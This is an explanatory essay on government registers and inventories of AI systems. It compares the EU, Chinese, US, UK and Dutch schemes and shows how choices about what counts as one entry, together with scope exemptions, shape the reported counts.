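# What registries and inventories of AI systems can and cannot make visible

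## Registers, inventories and licences, and the ones that exist for AI

A register of AI systems is an official list in which the party responsible for each system describes what it does and where people use it. Related lists are called inventories, repositories, filing systems or transparency records. Governments keep most of them, and banks and other firms keep some of their own. They exist because it is hard for outsiders to tell where AI is used. Someone who gets a letter refusing a benefit cannot tell from it whether software scored the claim, and a regulator cannot inspect that software without knowing it exists.

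Many of these lists already exist. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a study for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, started from an earlier tally of 83 online repositories of algorithms in public use. Public bodies at every level run them, as do universities, civil society groups and companies. Arriagada and Garrido class such repositories as "supply-driven" transparency, meaning that a government discloses before anyone asks. Demand-driven transparency, through a freedom-of-information request or a court order, only helps people who already suspect there is something to ask about. Probably the best argument for a list is that it can also inform people who have no such suspicion.

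### The parties and the parts

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and one example illustrates most of it. Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write, translate and summarise. It is a general-purpose model because it can do many different tasks and other firms can build it into many different products. A small software firm buys access to the model and builds a product that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The whole product, including the model, screen, database and instructions, is a system. A supermarket chain then buys the product and uses it to decide whom to interview.

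In the Act's terms, the first company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the supermarket is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current statute, reproduces the exact definitions. A provider is anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional use. One firm can be both, as the supermarket would be if its own programmers had built the ranking tool for its use.

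The Act defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It also defines "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model".

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system belongs to a class that is subject to the Act's main duties, such as software that sorts job applicants. The nearest American term is the high-impact use case, a federal use of AI as a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Such uses must therefore meet minimum safeguards. The European label applies to a product and the American one to an agency's use of a product, which greatly affects any count.

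### Who writes the entry, and what it does

People tend to lump together four instruments that work quite differently: the census, the register, the inventory and the licence.

In a census, the state does the counting, and it can send someone to visit people who would rather not be counted. When the Marquis de Vauban proposed a yearly census to Louis XIV in 1686, he suggested that the king could review in an hour, from his own office, the number of his subjects in each region and their wealth and poverty (the proposal opens the first chapter of James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, 1998). AI has little like this. The closest equivalents are lists compiled by outside bodies, such as the repository of Chilean government algorithms at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, one of the three that Arriagada and Garrido studied, but institutions contribute information even to these.

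A register requires the responsible party to report information, so the registrar doesn't have to look for it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must, in most cases, register both itself and the system in an EU database before the system goes on sale or into service. This costs the state little and collects details that only the registrant has, but it misses anyone who doesn't register.

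An inventory is a list that an organisation makes of what it holds or uses. Banks keep inventories of the models they use to price loans and estimate losses, which supervisors can see but the public cannot. For US federal agencies, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, sets the rules in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). With exceptions for defence and intelligence, each agency must list its uses of AI every year, send the list to OMB and post a public copy on its website. An agency that uses no AI must say so in an email to OMB and a notice on its website. This rule is sensible because a missing list could otherwise mean either that the agency used no AI or that it had not compiled a list.

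A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. Selling without registering is also unlawful if a firm must register first, but a licence differs from a register because someone has the power to refuse it. The AI Act contains both in a single article, on police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places. The police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and enter the system in the EU database. Each use also needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, who may grant it only on objective evidence that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police may start before registering the system or getting authorisation, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Nobody reviews the database entry for necessity, and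 the Act sets up no procedure for refusing it.

An instrument's name is a poor guide to whether it is a register, an inventory or a licence. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is in practice a set of public records that government bodies write about their own tools, which puts it somewhere between a register and an inventory, though its name suggests a technical standard. The Dutch Algorithm Register is much like it, despite the different name. China's authorities use the term "filing", and whether a filing amounts to a licence depends on what officials do with it.

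All four instruments serve what Scott calls legibility, which means putting people, land or activity into a form simple and standard enough for an administration to read from a distance. His main example is the forest, which officials of the early modern European state reduced, he writes (exaggerating "only slightly", by his own account), to the yearly revenue from its timber. That number left out the leaves that fed cattle, the bark that people used for medicines and tanning, and nearly all the animals, but it gave the crown something it could manage. Scott credits simplification with better-aimed taxation and conscription, but also with public-health measures and relief for the poor, and he does not object to it as such. He compares the results to "abridged maps", which show only the slice of life that interests the official. He also argues that a map backed by state power can change what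 it depicts. A land-tax map drawn up to identify taxable owners helps to create a system of ownership, because the law comes to enforce the map's categories. An AI register simplifies in the same way. The hiring tool becomes a name, a supplier, a purpose and a risk class, and anything without a field on the form is left out. The register would begin to change what it records when a supplier redesigned the product, or merely redescribed it, to fit a more convenient category.

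### The schemes in force or on the way

The main schemes for AI do not even list the same kind of thing.

| Scheme | Unit | Who files | Trigger | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | AI system, plus its use by public authorities | Provider; deployer if a public authority | Before sale or first use | Mostly public; police, migration and border entries restricted |
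| China, algorithm filing | Recommendation algorithm | Company offering the service | Power to sway opinion or mobilise the public | Short public entry; fuller file for the regulator |
| China, generative AI filing | Generative AI service | Company offering the service | Public launch of a service with similar power | Public list of services; rest of the file closed |
| US federal inventory | Use case | Federal agency | Yearly deadline | Public, with some withholding |
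| UK ATRS | Algorithmic tool | Central government body | Current use in public decisions or contact with the public | Public, with exemptions |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Algorithm | Government body | Use in public work | Public |
| New York City's lists | Algorithmic tool | City agency | Yearly report on tools in use | Public |
| Bank model inventories | Model | The bank itself | Development or use inside the bank | Closed, except to supervisors |
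| Compute reporting (EU) | General-purpose model | Provider | Training compute passes a legal threshold | Notice to the Commission, which publishes a list of models |

Training compute, in the last row, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

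The EU database for high-risk AI systems does not exist yet. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026) carries a news report of 28 July that the Commission will set it up only in the second half of 2027. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, along with the main duties that follow from that classification. The new date for systems that belong in the database is 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the separate article on the duty to register, so there appears to be a legal duty to enter systems in a database that does not exist, under a classification that does not yet apply. Presumably no provider will register before late 2027, though the law does not say so. Most of the database should be public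 once it opens, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026), an official summary of the article that creates it. The exceptions include entries on tests of systems in real-world conditions.

China's algorithm filing system has been running since 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, traced it to a regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees next. Companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their algorithms have "public opinion characteristics" and "social mobilization capabilities". Sheehan and Du found from the instruction manual for companies, which anyone could download from the registry's web page, that companies submit considerably more information than the public can read.

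The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is compulsory for all government departments, and for arm's-length agencies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends it to the rest of the public sector. The government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires records only for tools that significantly influence a decision-making process with public effect, or that interact directly with the general public.

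The schemes also differ in when they require a record. A European provider has to register before the first sale. In Britain, a UK government policy paper applies the duty to tools that a body is "currently using", so a department can buy a tool and prepare it for months before a record is due. The American inventory covers the most stages. OMB requires agencies to list uses in development or acquisition, pilots, uses in full operation and, one last time, those dropped since the previous year's list. A citizen who wants to object to a system before it is put to use is much better served by the European or American rule than by the British one.

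### From a definition to a decision

Registers, inventories and licences all depend on a sequence of steps, each of which works only on what the previous one let through. First, somebody has to define the unit of registration, the thing that gets one entry. Scope rules then settle which units belong in the list, and a trigger, such as a first sale or a yearly deadline, creates the duty to file. The registrant decides which legal category its system falls into (self-classification) and writes the entry. Somebody then has to check the entries and look for missing ones. Finally, somebody has to use the result, such as a regulator choosing whom to inspect, a journalist, or a person with a grievance.

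The hiring tool can be missed at any of these points. The software firm may think of its ranking as an ordinary formula and never ask whether it is AI, in which case there is no unit to register and nobody files anything. Or the firm may accept that the tool is AI but decide that it only does preparatory work for a human recruiter. The AI Act allows some exceptions of that sort, though never for a system that profiles people, which software ranking job applicants very likely does. The firm would still have to register, but as the provider of a system that is not high-risk, so an inspector checking the high-risk entries would not see it. Or the firm may file everything correctly, but no official ever reads the entry. A rejected applicant who searches the database might then find the tool and its maker, but not the supermarket, because only public authorities have to register their use.

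Losses compound at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 hiring tools that a well-informed citizen would want to know about. The scope rules catch 80 of them. Providers file 80 per cent of those, which makes 64, and choose the right category for 80 per cent of what they file, which leaves about 51. About half the tools are therefore either absent or in the wrong category. Coverage, the usual measure of success, is the share of units in scope that are in the register. It is still 80 per cent here, because it leaves out the 20 tools that the scope rules missed and counts the 13 misfiled tools as registered.

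Checking can recover some of what earlier steps lost, but only if the checker has another source of information. An official who only reads the entries can spot an empty field but not a missing entry. OMB's guidance mostly describes this limited kind of check, saying that OMB will work with agencies to review their submissions against the required data fields. The European rules on general-purpose models go further. Under Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, if the Commission learns of a model that presents systemic risks and that no provider has notified it about, it can designate the model anyway. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to candidates.

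## What counts as one entry

Before anyone can say how much AI a government or a country uses, someone has to decide what counts as one entry. That decision can multiply the total by 80 even if the AI in use stays the same. Census offices had the same problem long before AI, and from their old instructions to enumerators we can see how the numbers changed when the wording did.

### Hearths, households and housewives

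Tax officials once counted fireplaces because, unlike people, fireplaces didn't move. In *Biopower and the Avalanche of Printed Numbers*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes how hearths and windows were a basis of taxation and, for a long time, the most reliable guide to the size of the population. A hearth count identifies the rich, whose houses have many fireplaces, but it doesn't distinguish a family of eight with one fireplace from a widow living alone with one.

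The first three American censuses, from 1790 to 1810, recorded the economic activities of families. *Women's Work and Women's Households* (Folbre and Abel, 1989) traces how the census came to count individuals with occupations instead. The census asked men over 15 for an occupation from 1850, and women from 1860. In 1870 it told enumerators to write "housekeeper" only for someone who received a wage for the work. If a woman kept house for her own family and had no other gainful occupation, enumerators wrote "keeping house", and officials left her out of the occupation totals. Men did not need to receive a wage to be included in those totals.

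So cooking and cleaning were an occupation in somebody else's house but not in one's own. These women were in the census, on the enumerator's sheet like everyone else, and disappeared only from the totals. In 1878 the Association for the Advancement of Women, a group of prominent feminists, complained to Congress that the census had overlooked more than twelve million women as labourers or producers. No one at the census replied in print. (Folbre has also written a history of the idea behind the rule, the "unproductive housewife" of nineteenth-century economics.)

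The rules also hid many women who did earn money. The census recorded only one occupation per person, and a married woman who took in boarders was likely to describe herself as a housewife. In 1910 the census told enumerators to record as a farm labourer any woman who regularly worked outdoors on the family farm, even without wages. The percentage of women recorded with an occupation rose sharply, then fell in 1920 when the census dropped the instruction. Presumably both changes came from the instruction rather than from changes in how many women did farm work.

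Statisticians argued for decades about which figure was wrong. Alba Edwards, who ran the occupation statistics from 1910, wanted to discount that year's rise as an anomaly. A. J. Jaffe argued in 1956 that the 1910 census was the most reliable before 1940. Most labour economists have acknowledged errors but thought them small and easy to adjust for. Folbre and Abel reject this view. Whatever the size of the errors, the published series shows a boom and a slump in women's work that mostly reflect changes in the census instructions.

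Counting households caused similar trouble. Folbre and Abel argue that the census definitions of a family and its head hid early changes in how people lived, which foreshadowed the later growth in households headed by women alone. As late as 1976, a group of social scientists objected that "head of household" had no objective validity, since it could mean the person in charge or the person who owned the house.

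"Counting is hungry for categories," Hacking writes, and officials who need categories invent them. Factory inspectors and Board of Trade staff in nineteenth-century Britain designed occupational classes that were easy to count, and people have fallen into those classes ever since. In a later lecture, *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) called one part of this the looping effect. When investigators study a kind of person, the attention changes those people, and the description no longer quite fits them.

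If classing a chatbot as a public-facing service changes how it behaves, the change has to come from its makers, because the chatbot does not learn of the label and respond to it. There is little evidence so far that makers have responded to a category. The best candidate comes from China, where products for the public go through a much harder review than products for business customers. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous analysis by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, raises the possibility that some companies may turn towards business customers as a result.

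### From the model to the agent

The units on offer for AI run roughly from what a developer makes to what a user does with it.

Engineers use "model" to mean the set of numbers that training produces, together with the program structure that uses them. Counting models shows who can build them and how concentrated that ability is. It doesn't measure their use, because a model behind two thousand products and a model never run outside a laboratory each get one entry.

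Developers also retrain and replace models, often under the same product name, so a list could give each version its own entry. This would separate the model tested in spring from the altered one in use by autumn, but it would create many near-duplicates. The Chinese regulator seems to handle at least some changes by amending existing entries. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of generative AI filings for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 133 new services and one change to an existing filing. The running total rose by 133, so the changed service is still one entry. Readers cannot tell from the total whether a service has changed substantially since it was filed.

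A fine-tuned variant is a finished model trained further, on a smaller set of examples, to suit a particular job. This is cheap, and anyone can do it to an open model, which is free to download. Listing variants separately shows who altered what, which matters because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards that the original developer trained in. It can also make an industry look far more inventive than it is. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of Chinese registration data from April 2025, found 971 entries described as a "large model". It suggests that most were probably lightly fine-tuned copies of a few well-known models. That guess is plausible, but the public entries don't contain enough information to confirm it or rule it out.

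A count of systems includes a model once for each product built on it, and each product once, however many customers it has. A service is a system that a company offers to others, so the same software can be two services if the company sells it in two ways. A count of services also leaves out systems that nobody has offered yet. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36kr that China had 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had completed registration. Sixty of the 305 came from academic research institutions, which may never have intended to put them online.

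The American inventory counts use cases. OMB defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, procures or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. This unit is the closest to what citizens worry about, because it distinguishes a language model that books meeting rooms from the same model assessing benefit claims, which a list of models would not. The definition's weakness is that it doesn't say how specific a scenario must be. An agency could count drafting letters as one use case, or count letters to pensioners and letters to employers separately.

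A deployment is one installation in one organisation. A registry that counts deployments shows how far a product has spread and which organisations an inspector could visit, but an organisation that uses the product for one trivial task counts the same as one that uses it for ten serious tasks.

Agents are the hardest systems to fit into a registry. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A registrar could count the design, the account under which the agent acts, or every running copy. Copies may start and finish within minutes, so they are too short-lived for a yearly list. If the registrar counts designs, an agent that runs once a week gets one line, and so does one that runs in ten thousand copies at a time. An agent may also use models from several companies, so it does not belong under any one model's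 entry. None of the main schemes uses the agent as its unit.

### One model in forty hospitals

Suppose a firm downloads an open model and fine-tunes it into three chatbots, one for emergency departments, one for maternity wards and one for outpatient clinics. Forty hospitals buy one chatbot each. Every hospital uses its chatbot for the same two tasks, summarising patients' notes and drafting letters to patients.

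| Unit | Entries |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1 |
| Fine-tuned variant, or system | 3 |
| Deployment | 40 |
| Use case, counted hospital by hospital | 80 |
| Compute report from the firm | Possibly 0 |

The last row may be zero because fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the computing used in the original training, so the firm may never come near a legal threshold. If the original developer passed one, its report would cover the base model and contain nothing about hospitals.

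Which of these numbers is useful depends on what has gone wrong. If the base model itself gets drug doses wrong, all forty hospitals need a warning. If the firm introduced the fault when it fine-tuned the maternity chatbot, only that chatbot's buyers need one, and a list of models would not help find them. If the summaries are fine but the letters are misleading, half of the 80 use cases are affected. A regulator would like to be able to move from any row to any other, which requires identifiers that link the units.

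Even with a single unit, the count can vary. Suppose one government department ran all forty hospitals and reported them under the American rules. It could enter two use cases, because there are two tasks, or six, because each of the three chatbots does both tasks, or 80, if every hospital reported both tasks for itself. OMB's definition seems to permit all three. The department might enter no individual use cases if it treated both tasks as everyday office uses that agencies may report collectively. In the EU database, assuming the chatbots were high-risk, the firm would enter three systems and each public hospital would enter its own use, for a total of up to 43 entries.

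These counts can differ without anyone cheating. A department that wants to look modern has a reason to enter 80, and one with a small compliance office has a reason to enter two. An official with neither motive would still have to pick a number.

### How much of the American growth is new use

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 individual use cases submitted by 56 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the increase over 2024 as 105 per cent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives it as about 70 per cent.

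Both figures are calculated correctly, but they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive started from 1,757. That fits *AI in Action* (2025), in which Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported on 15 January 2025 that 37 agencies had disclosed more than 1,700 uses. OMB continued to process updates, and by 23 January the total was 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, according to its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The 2024 inventory therefore grew by about a fifth after its first count, apparently through paperwork alone. The later total is the better base for comparison because it is more complete, so 70 per cent is the fairer figure.

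The number of agencies is also uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by Valerie Wirtschafter, reports that 41 agencies documented use cases in 2025. Perhaps the other 15 made submissions with no individual uses to list.

NASA is the largest single reason to distrust the growth rate. It reported 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, an increase that accounts for more than a quarter of the whole government's. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much. It had begun to include research and development that it had not reported before. Without NASA, the government's total grew from 2,115 entries to 3,186, or about 51 per cent.

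The Department of Energy's counts are even odder. A table by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, lists 178 use cases for the department in 2023 and 79 in 2024, and the department reported 340 in 2025. It seems very unlikely that it abandoned more than half its AI in one year and then quadrupled the remainder in the next. FedScoop reports that the department attributed an earlier rise, in 2023, to a clarification of what counted as research and development. Excluding Energy as well as NASA reduces growth to about 40 per cent, though some of Energy's increase is surely real.

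The rule on research did change between the two years. For 2024, OMB left out research and development unless the AI was already controlling or significantly influencing decisions about individuals, or had an approved agreement to move into operation. For 2025, OMB kept those two exceptions and added one for research meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency's own use. Much of a research agency's AI work could fit that description. The added exception may account for several hundred entries, much as the 1910 instruction to enumerators accounted for many farm labourers.

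Wirtschafter matched somewhat more than 1,000 use cases between the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. That leaves around 2,600 entries in the 2025 list with no obvious predecessor and about 1,100 in the 2024 list with no obvious successor. Some of the 2,600 are new uses, and some are old uses that an agency has reported for the first time. Others were listed in 2024 under a different name and went unmatched because many agencies do not give their entries a lasting identifier. The published data do not show how large each group is.

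Agencies also differed in what they counted as a use case. Brookings found that some had listed R and Stata, two ordinary statistics programs, as AI use cases, occasionally more than once, while others that presumably use the same programs had not. Some had listed the same tool again for each office that used it. PATTERN, a tool that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, appears to be in the Justice Department's inventory twice, with a different risk label each time. Government Executive counted 102 use cases that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, where a list of products would have one line for Copilot, or a handful. Early inventories had similar problems. When GAO checked those of 20 agencies, two of them contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

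When FedScoop asked whether the growth was better reporting or new use, Wirtschafter answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." The evidence does not support a much more precise answer. There are decent signs of real growth, since most agencies reported more entries than the year before and more of the entries describe AI in active operation. But not all 3,611 entries are in operation. About 9 per cent are retired uses, and among the entries whose stage of development Brookings could find, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or had not started.

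The total can also understate growth in use. A senior OMB official told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. That may be the biggest change in how federal staff use AI, yet each chatbot might add only one entry to the inventory, or none. An agency that bought three specialised tools for a dozen scientists could easily add more entries.

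People who report the totals tend to forget this. Martorana wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" in a year, when it was the number of entries that had more than doubled. Smith (2026) described the use cases in pilot or operation as "over 1,800 systems" in the trade press article *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Because 102 of the entries run on Copilot, there are certainly fewer distinct systems than use cases.

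### China's overlapping lists

China publishes two running totals for generative AI, one of filed services and one of registered products. A company files a generative service that can sway public opinion, and the national regulator lists it. If a company's product only calls an already filed model through an API, the company registers the product with a local office instead.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. The business outlet Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports totals of 988 and 598 by 30 June 2026. The newest figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, for 31 October, are 1,245 and 955.

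Registrations are quickly catching up with filings. In May and June the authorities added 120 filings and 68 registrations, and in September and October they added 133 filings and 224 registrations. Someone who followed only the filings would see a steady supply of new services and miss the surge in registered products built on other companies' models. The totals don't show whether those products are new or existing ones that were registered late, a limit they share with the American inventory. The combined total of 2,200 mixes models, services and features inside apps, so it isn't a count of China's generative AI products. A company that builds a homework helper on someone else's filed model adds one registration. If it fine-tuned its own copy of an open model for the same purpose, it might have to file a service instead, even though the pupil using the helper would notice no difference.

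The older algorithm registry, which began with recommendation algorithms, is still running alongside these lists. Since late 2022 it has also covered "deep synthesis", a legal category that largely overlaps with generative AI. In April 2025 Trivium China counted 3,234 deep-synthesis entries there and added the 505 generative services on the newer list, for a total of 3,739 tools. Trivium warned of a few duplicates, but there may be more. According to Bit Wise, a company typically files with the older registry first, and the authorities then ask it for the newer, stricter filing if the product is open to the public. If all 505 services had followed that route, the number of distinct tools would be no higher than 3,234.

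One model can also appear twice within the older registry. Its rules require both a "service provider" and a company that gives "technology support" to file. Baidu, the search company, filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for the app and website that consumers use, and once as technology support, for what it sells to businesses. This is reasonable if the regulator wants to know about each channel through which a model reaches people, but it means that the number of entries is not the number of models.

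Even official pages sometimes count registered services as models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) announced that the city had over 200 registered "large models", 30 per cent of the national total, although the regulator's list counts services. Rankings of companies by number of entries have the same problem. Trivium China attributed 66 entries to Alibaba and its affiliates, while DeepSeek, whose model had startled the industry a few months earlier, had three. The 66 included a customer-service bot for an online shop, a tool that writes meeting minutes and an algorithm that generates videos of people dancing.

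## Which systems the scope rules leave out

One of Alibaba's entries in China's registry is for a tool that writes meeting minutes. Under OMB's guidance, an American federal agency that uses similar software in its own meetings doesn't have to list it separately and can instead certify on a form that it uses AI for that sort of task. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) doesn't require a British department to record such a tool at all. These differences come from the scope rules, so systems can be missing from a registry even when everyone follows the rules and files honestly.

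Some scope rules exempt a sector, such as defence, and others admit only systems above a certain level of risk. Some leave out software that is too common to be worth listing, or systems that are still in development or never leave the organisation that built them. Others require an entry but keep it from the public.

The usual reasons for leaving systems out are security, burden and readability. An entry might help an enemy or a fraudster, writing it takes staff time, and a long list of trivial software makes it harder for someone to find the program that scored their benefit claim. These are good reasons, but they don't all support the same exemptions. A security risk is a reason to keep an entry from the public, but much less often a reason to keep it from an oversight body. Burden is a reason to shorten an entry, and a search filter may be enough to make a long list readable.

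### Defence and intelligence

In the United States, OMB's guidance excuses the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from submitting or publishing an inventory, and lets every other agency leave out AI that is part of a national security system. In American law, that term covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, but not routine software for payroll, finance, logistics or personnel. If the Defense Department followed the same rule as other agencies, it could still leave out its targeting software, but it would have to list software such as a program that screens civilian job applicants. The department-wide exemption therefore mostly excludes additional systems for which the case for secrecy is weak.

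Agencies may waive the minimum safeguards for a high-impact use, but they must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it. Only the intelligence agencies are exempt from that duty, so a reader could in principle learn that the Defense Department had waived a safeguard on a system that appears in no inventory.

Britain's Ministry of Defence was among the first departments required to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The British policy leaves out bodies that are not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence services. For other bodies, scope depends on the individual tool. In one of the policy's model entries, for a defence tool, the department withholds the purposes of the datasets, gives the reason, and publishes the other fields.

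In Osborne Clarke's text, the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. If an army and a police force buy the same image-recognition software, only the army's use is exempt. The exemption is narrow, though a government could widen it by stretching the term "national security".

In the Netherlands, all algorithms for military purposes are exempt from publication. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Planning en Voortgang Algoritmeregister* (2025), a letter to parliament, reported two entries in the national register: a dashboard on the readiness of the armed forces, and software that blacks out text in documents before their release under freedom-of-information law. Even for its non-military algorithms, the ministry will publish only an outline, without technical details.

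The ministry also gave a reason unrelated to secrecy: preparing the armed forces for a possible conflict matters more than filling in the register. That may well be the right priority, but any overstretched ministry could make the same argument. The ministry was still looking for algorithms that affect citizens and expected to finish at the end of 2025, so until then the lack of entries was partly due to the unfinished search.

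### Entries that only officials can read

The EU database will have a secure section for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. These systems include lie detectors, software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, and tools that help officials examine asylum applications. Only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise such systems may read the entries.

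The argument for secrecy is that people who know about a system could learn to evade it. This is plausible for a tool that selects travellers to search. It is much weaker for a tool used to assess the evidence in an asylum claim, where the applicant has a particularly strong need to know that the tool exists. The Act treats both the same way and does not require anyone to show that publishing a particular entry would do harm.

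The secret entries are also shorter than the public ones. Providers don't have to describe the data the system uses or how it works, and a police force doesn't have to summarise its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The public can't read this section anyway, so the omissions only keep information from supervisors, who will have to ask for it separately. A shorter file might do less damage if someone steals it, but it is hard to see any other security reason for these gaps.

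AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead of the EU database. This rule covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A public list of the software that keeps power stations safe could help saboteurs. But the article that creates the rule gives it only one sentence, which does not specify what an entry must contain or who may read it. The rule also splits the information between countries. If waterworks in five countries rely on the same faulty product, each national register would show only one of them. A secure section in the EU database would have kept the information in one place without making it public.

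British and American officials decide case by case instead. A British department must imagine that someone has requested the full record under freedom-of-information law. It publishes what it would release and removes or blurs what it would withhold. It withholds the entire record only if it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. The policy recommends marking a withheld field "EXEMPT" and giving a reason, so that readers can see something is missing. Departments may also withhold suppliers' commercial secrets, but the policy warns that doing so too broadly would undermine the scheme.

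The weakness of this test is that the request is hypothetical. Someone who makes a real request can challenge a refusal before the Information Commissioner, but nobody can challenge the withholding of a record they don't know exists.

American agencies may withhold a use case from the public list if publishing it would be inconsistent with law or government policy. They may not withhold one to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, to avoid embarrassment, or just because the tool never deals with the public. OMB receives the withheld entries whether or not agencies stay within those limits. This arrangement fits the security argument better than the European design does, because the supervisor reads the entry the public would have read.

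### Software too ordinary to list

OMB's guidance names twenty common uses of AI that agencies may report collectively, including scheduling meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, writing code, summarising long reports and unlocking phones with facial recognition. OMB explains that listing every use of off-the-shelf software has become impracticable. An agency certifies which of the twenty it has and publishes that list. A use shared by many offices needs only one mention. Any use the agency considers high-impact still needs a separate entry.

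Little is lost by leaving face recognition on a phone out of the inventory. But OMB defines the exemption by task, and the same task can be trivial in one office and serious in another. "Prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails" describes sorting a press office's inbox, but it seems to apply equally to an inbox where veterans complain about late payments. A complaint that the software ranks last there may wait for weeks. The exception for high-impact uses probably wouldn't bring such a system back into the inventory, because sorting email is rarely a principal basis for a decision.

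The British policy draws this line in a better place because it considers how a tool affects or deals with the public. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record when it digitises an archive, but it may need one when it digitises application forms, since applicants whose handwriting it reads badly might do worse. Using Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a civil service meeting is out of scope, while a tool that summarises citizens' responses to a public consultation is in scope. Officials have to think harder to apply this rule than to check a list of tasks, which is a real drawback for a large department.

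The policy's scope rule is doubtful in some borderline cases. One of its examples of an out-of-scope tool matches records that may belong to the same person, to clean up a database. If the tool merges two people's records by mistake and a caseworker later relies on the result, one of them could be chased for the other's debts.

A chatbot that a whole agency uses may appear in the certified list only as "generating first drafts". If its developer shipped a faulty update, the list wouldn't show which agencies were affected. Adding one line per product, with a rough number of users, would help a great deal and take little work, because agencies already know how many licences they pay for.

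### Only the risky ones

The EU database is mainly for high-risk systems, but it doesn't cover all of them. The duty to register applies to the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Systems that are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, toys or medical devices, don't have to be registered. Medical devices have their own EU database, so some of this omission avoids duplication.

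Dutch figures show how much a high-risk list can miss. The guidance for the national register sorts algorithms into four categories:

- A: high-risk under the AI Act
- B: other algorithms with an impact on citizens or organisations
- C: algorithms that a body publishes for other reasons
- D: algorithms that qualify for an exemption

The Dutch Ministry of Defence describes category B as algorithms that have direct legal consequences for people or that influence how the government classifies a person or group. The government first promised to register at least the high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025. Parliament then passed a motion asking every ministry for a plan to register category B as well.

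The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025) replied that June with figures for its four bodies.

| Body | A | B | C | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Administration | 0 | 84 | not given | 35 |
| Customs | 0 | 48 | not given | 48 |
| Benefits agency | 0 | 26 | 20 | 5 |
| Policy department | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

A register limited to high-risk AI would have had no entries for the whole ministry, although the ministry's own staff counted 166 algorithms that affect people or organisations. That total is approximate because the benefits agency had already grouped related algorithms. This gap matters more in the Netherlands than in most places because, in the childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused many thousands of parents of fraud, and a risk-scoring algorithm helped choose whom to check.

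The AI Act's scope helps explain the zeros. Its annex of high-risk uses has no heading for taxation, so a program that selects tax returns for audit can affect millions of people and still not count as high-risk. The Dutch register also covers algorithms too simple to count as AI. The benefits agency's zero is more surprising, because the annex does list systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The ministry didn't explain that zero, and all these figures come from its own classification.

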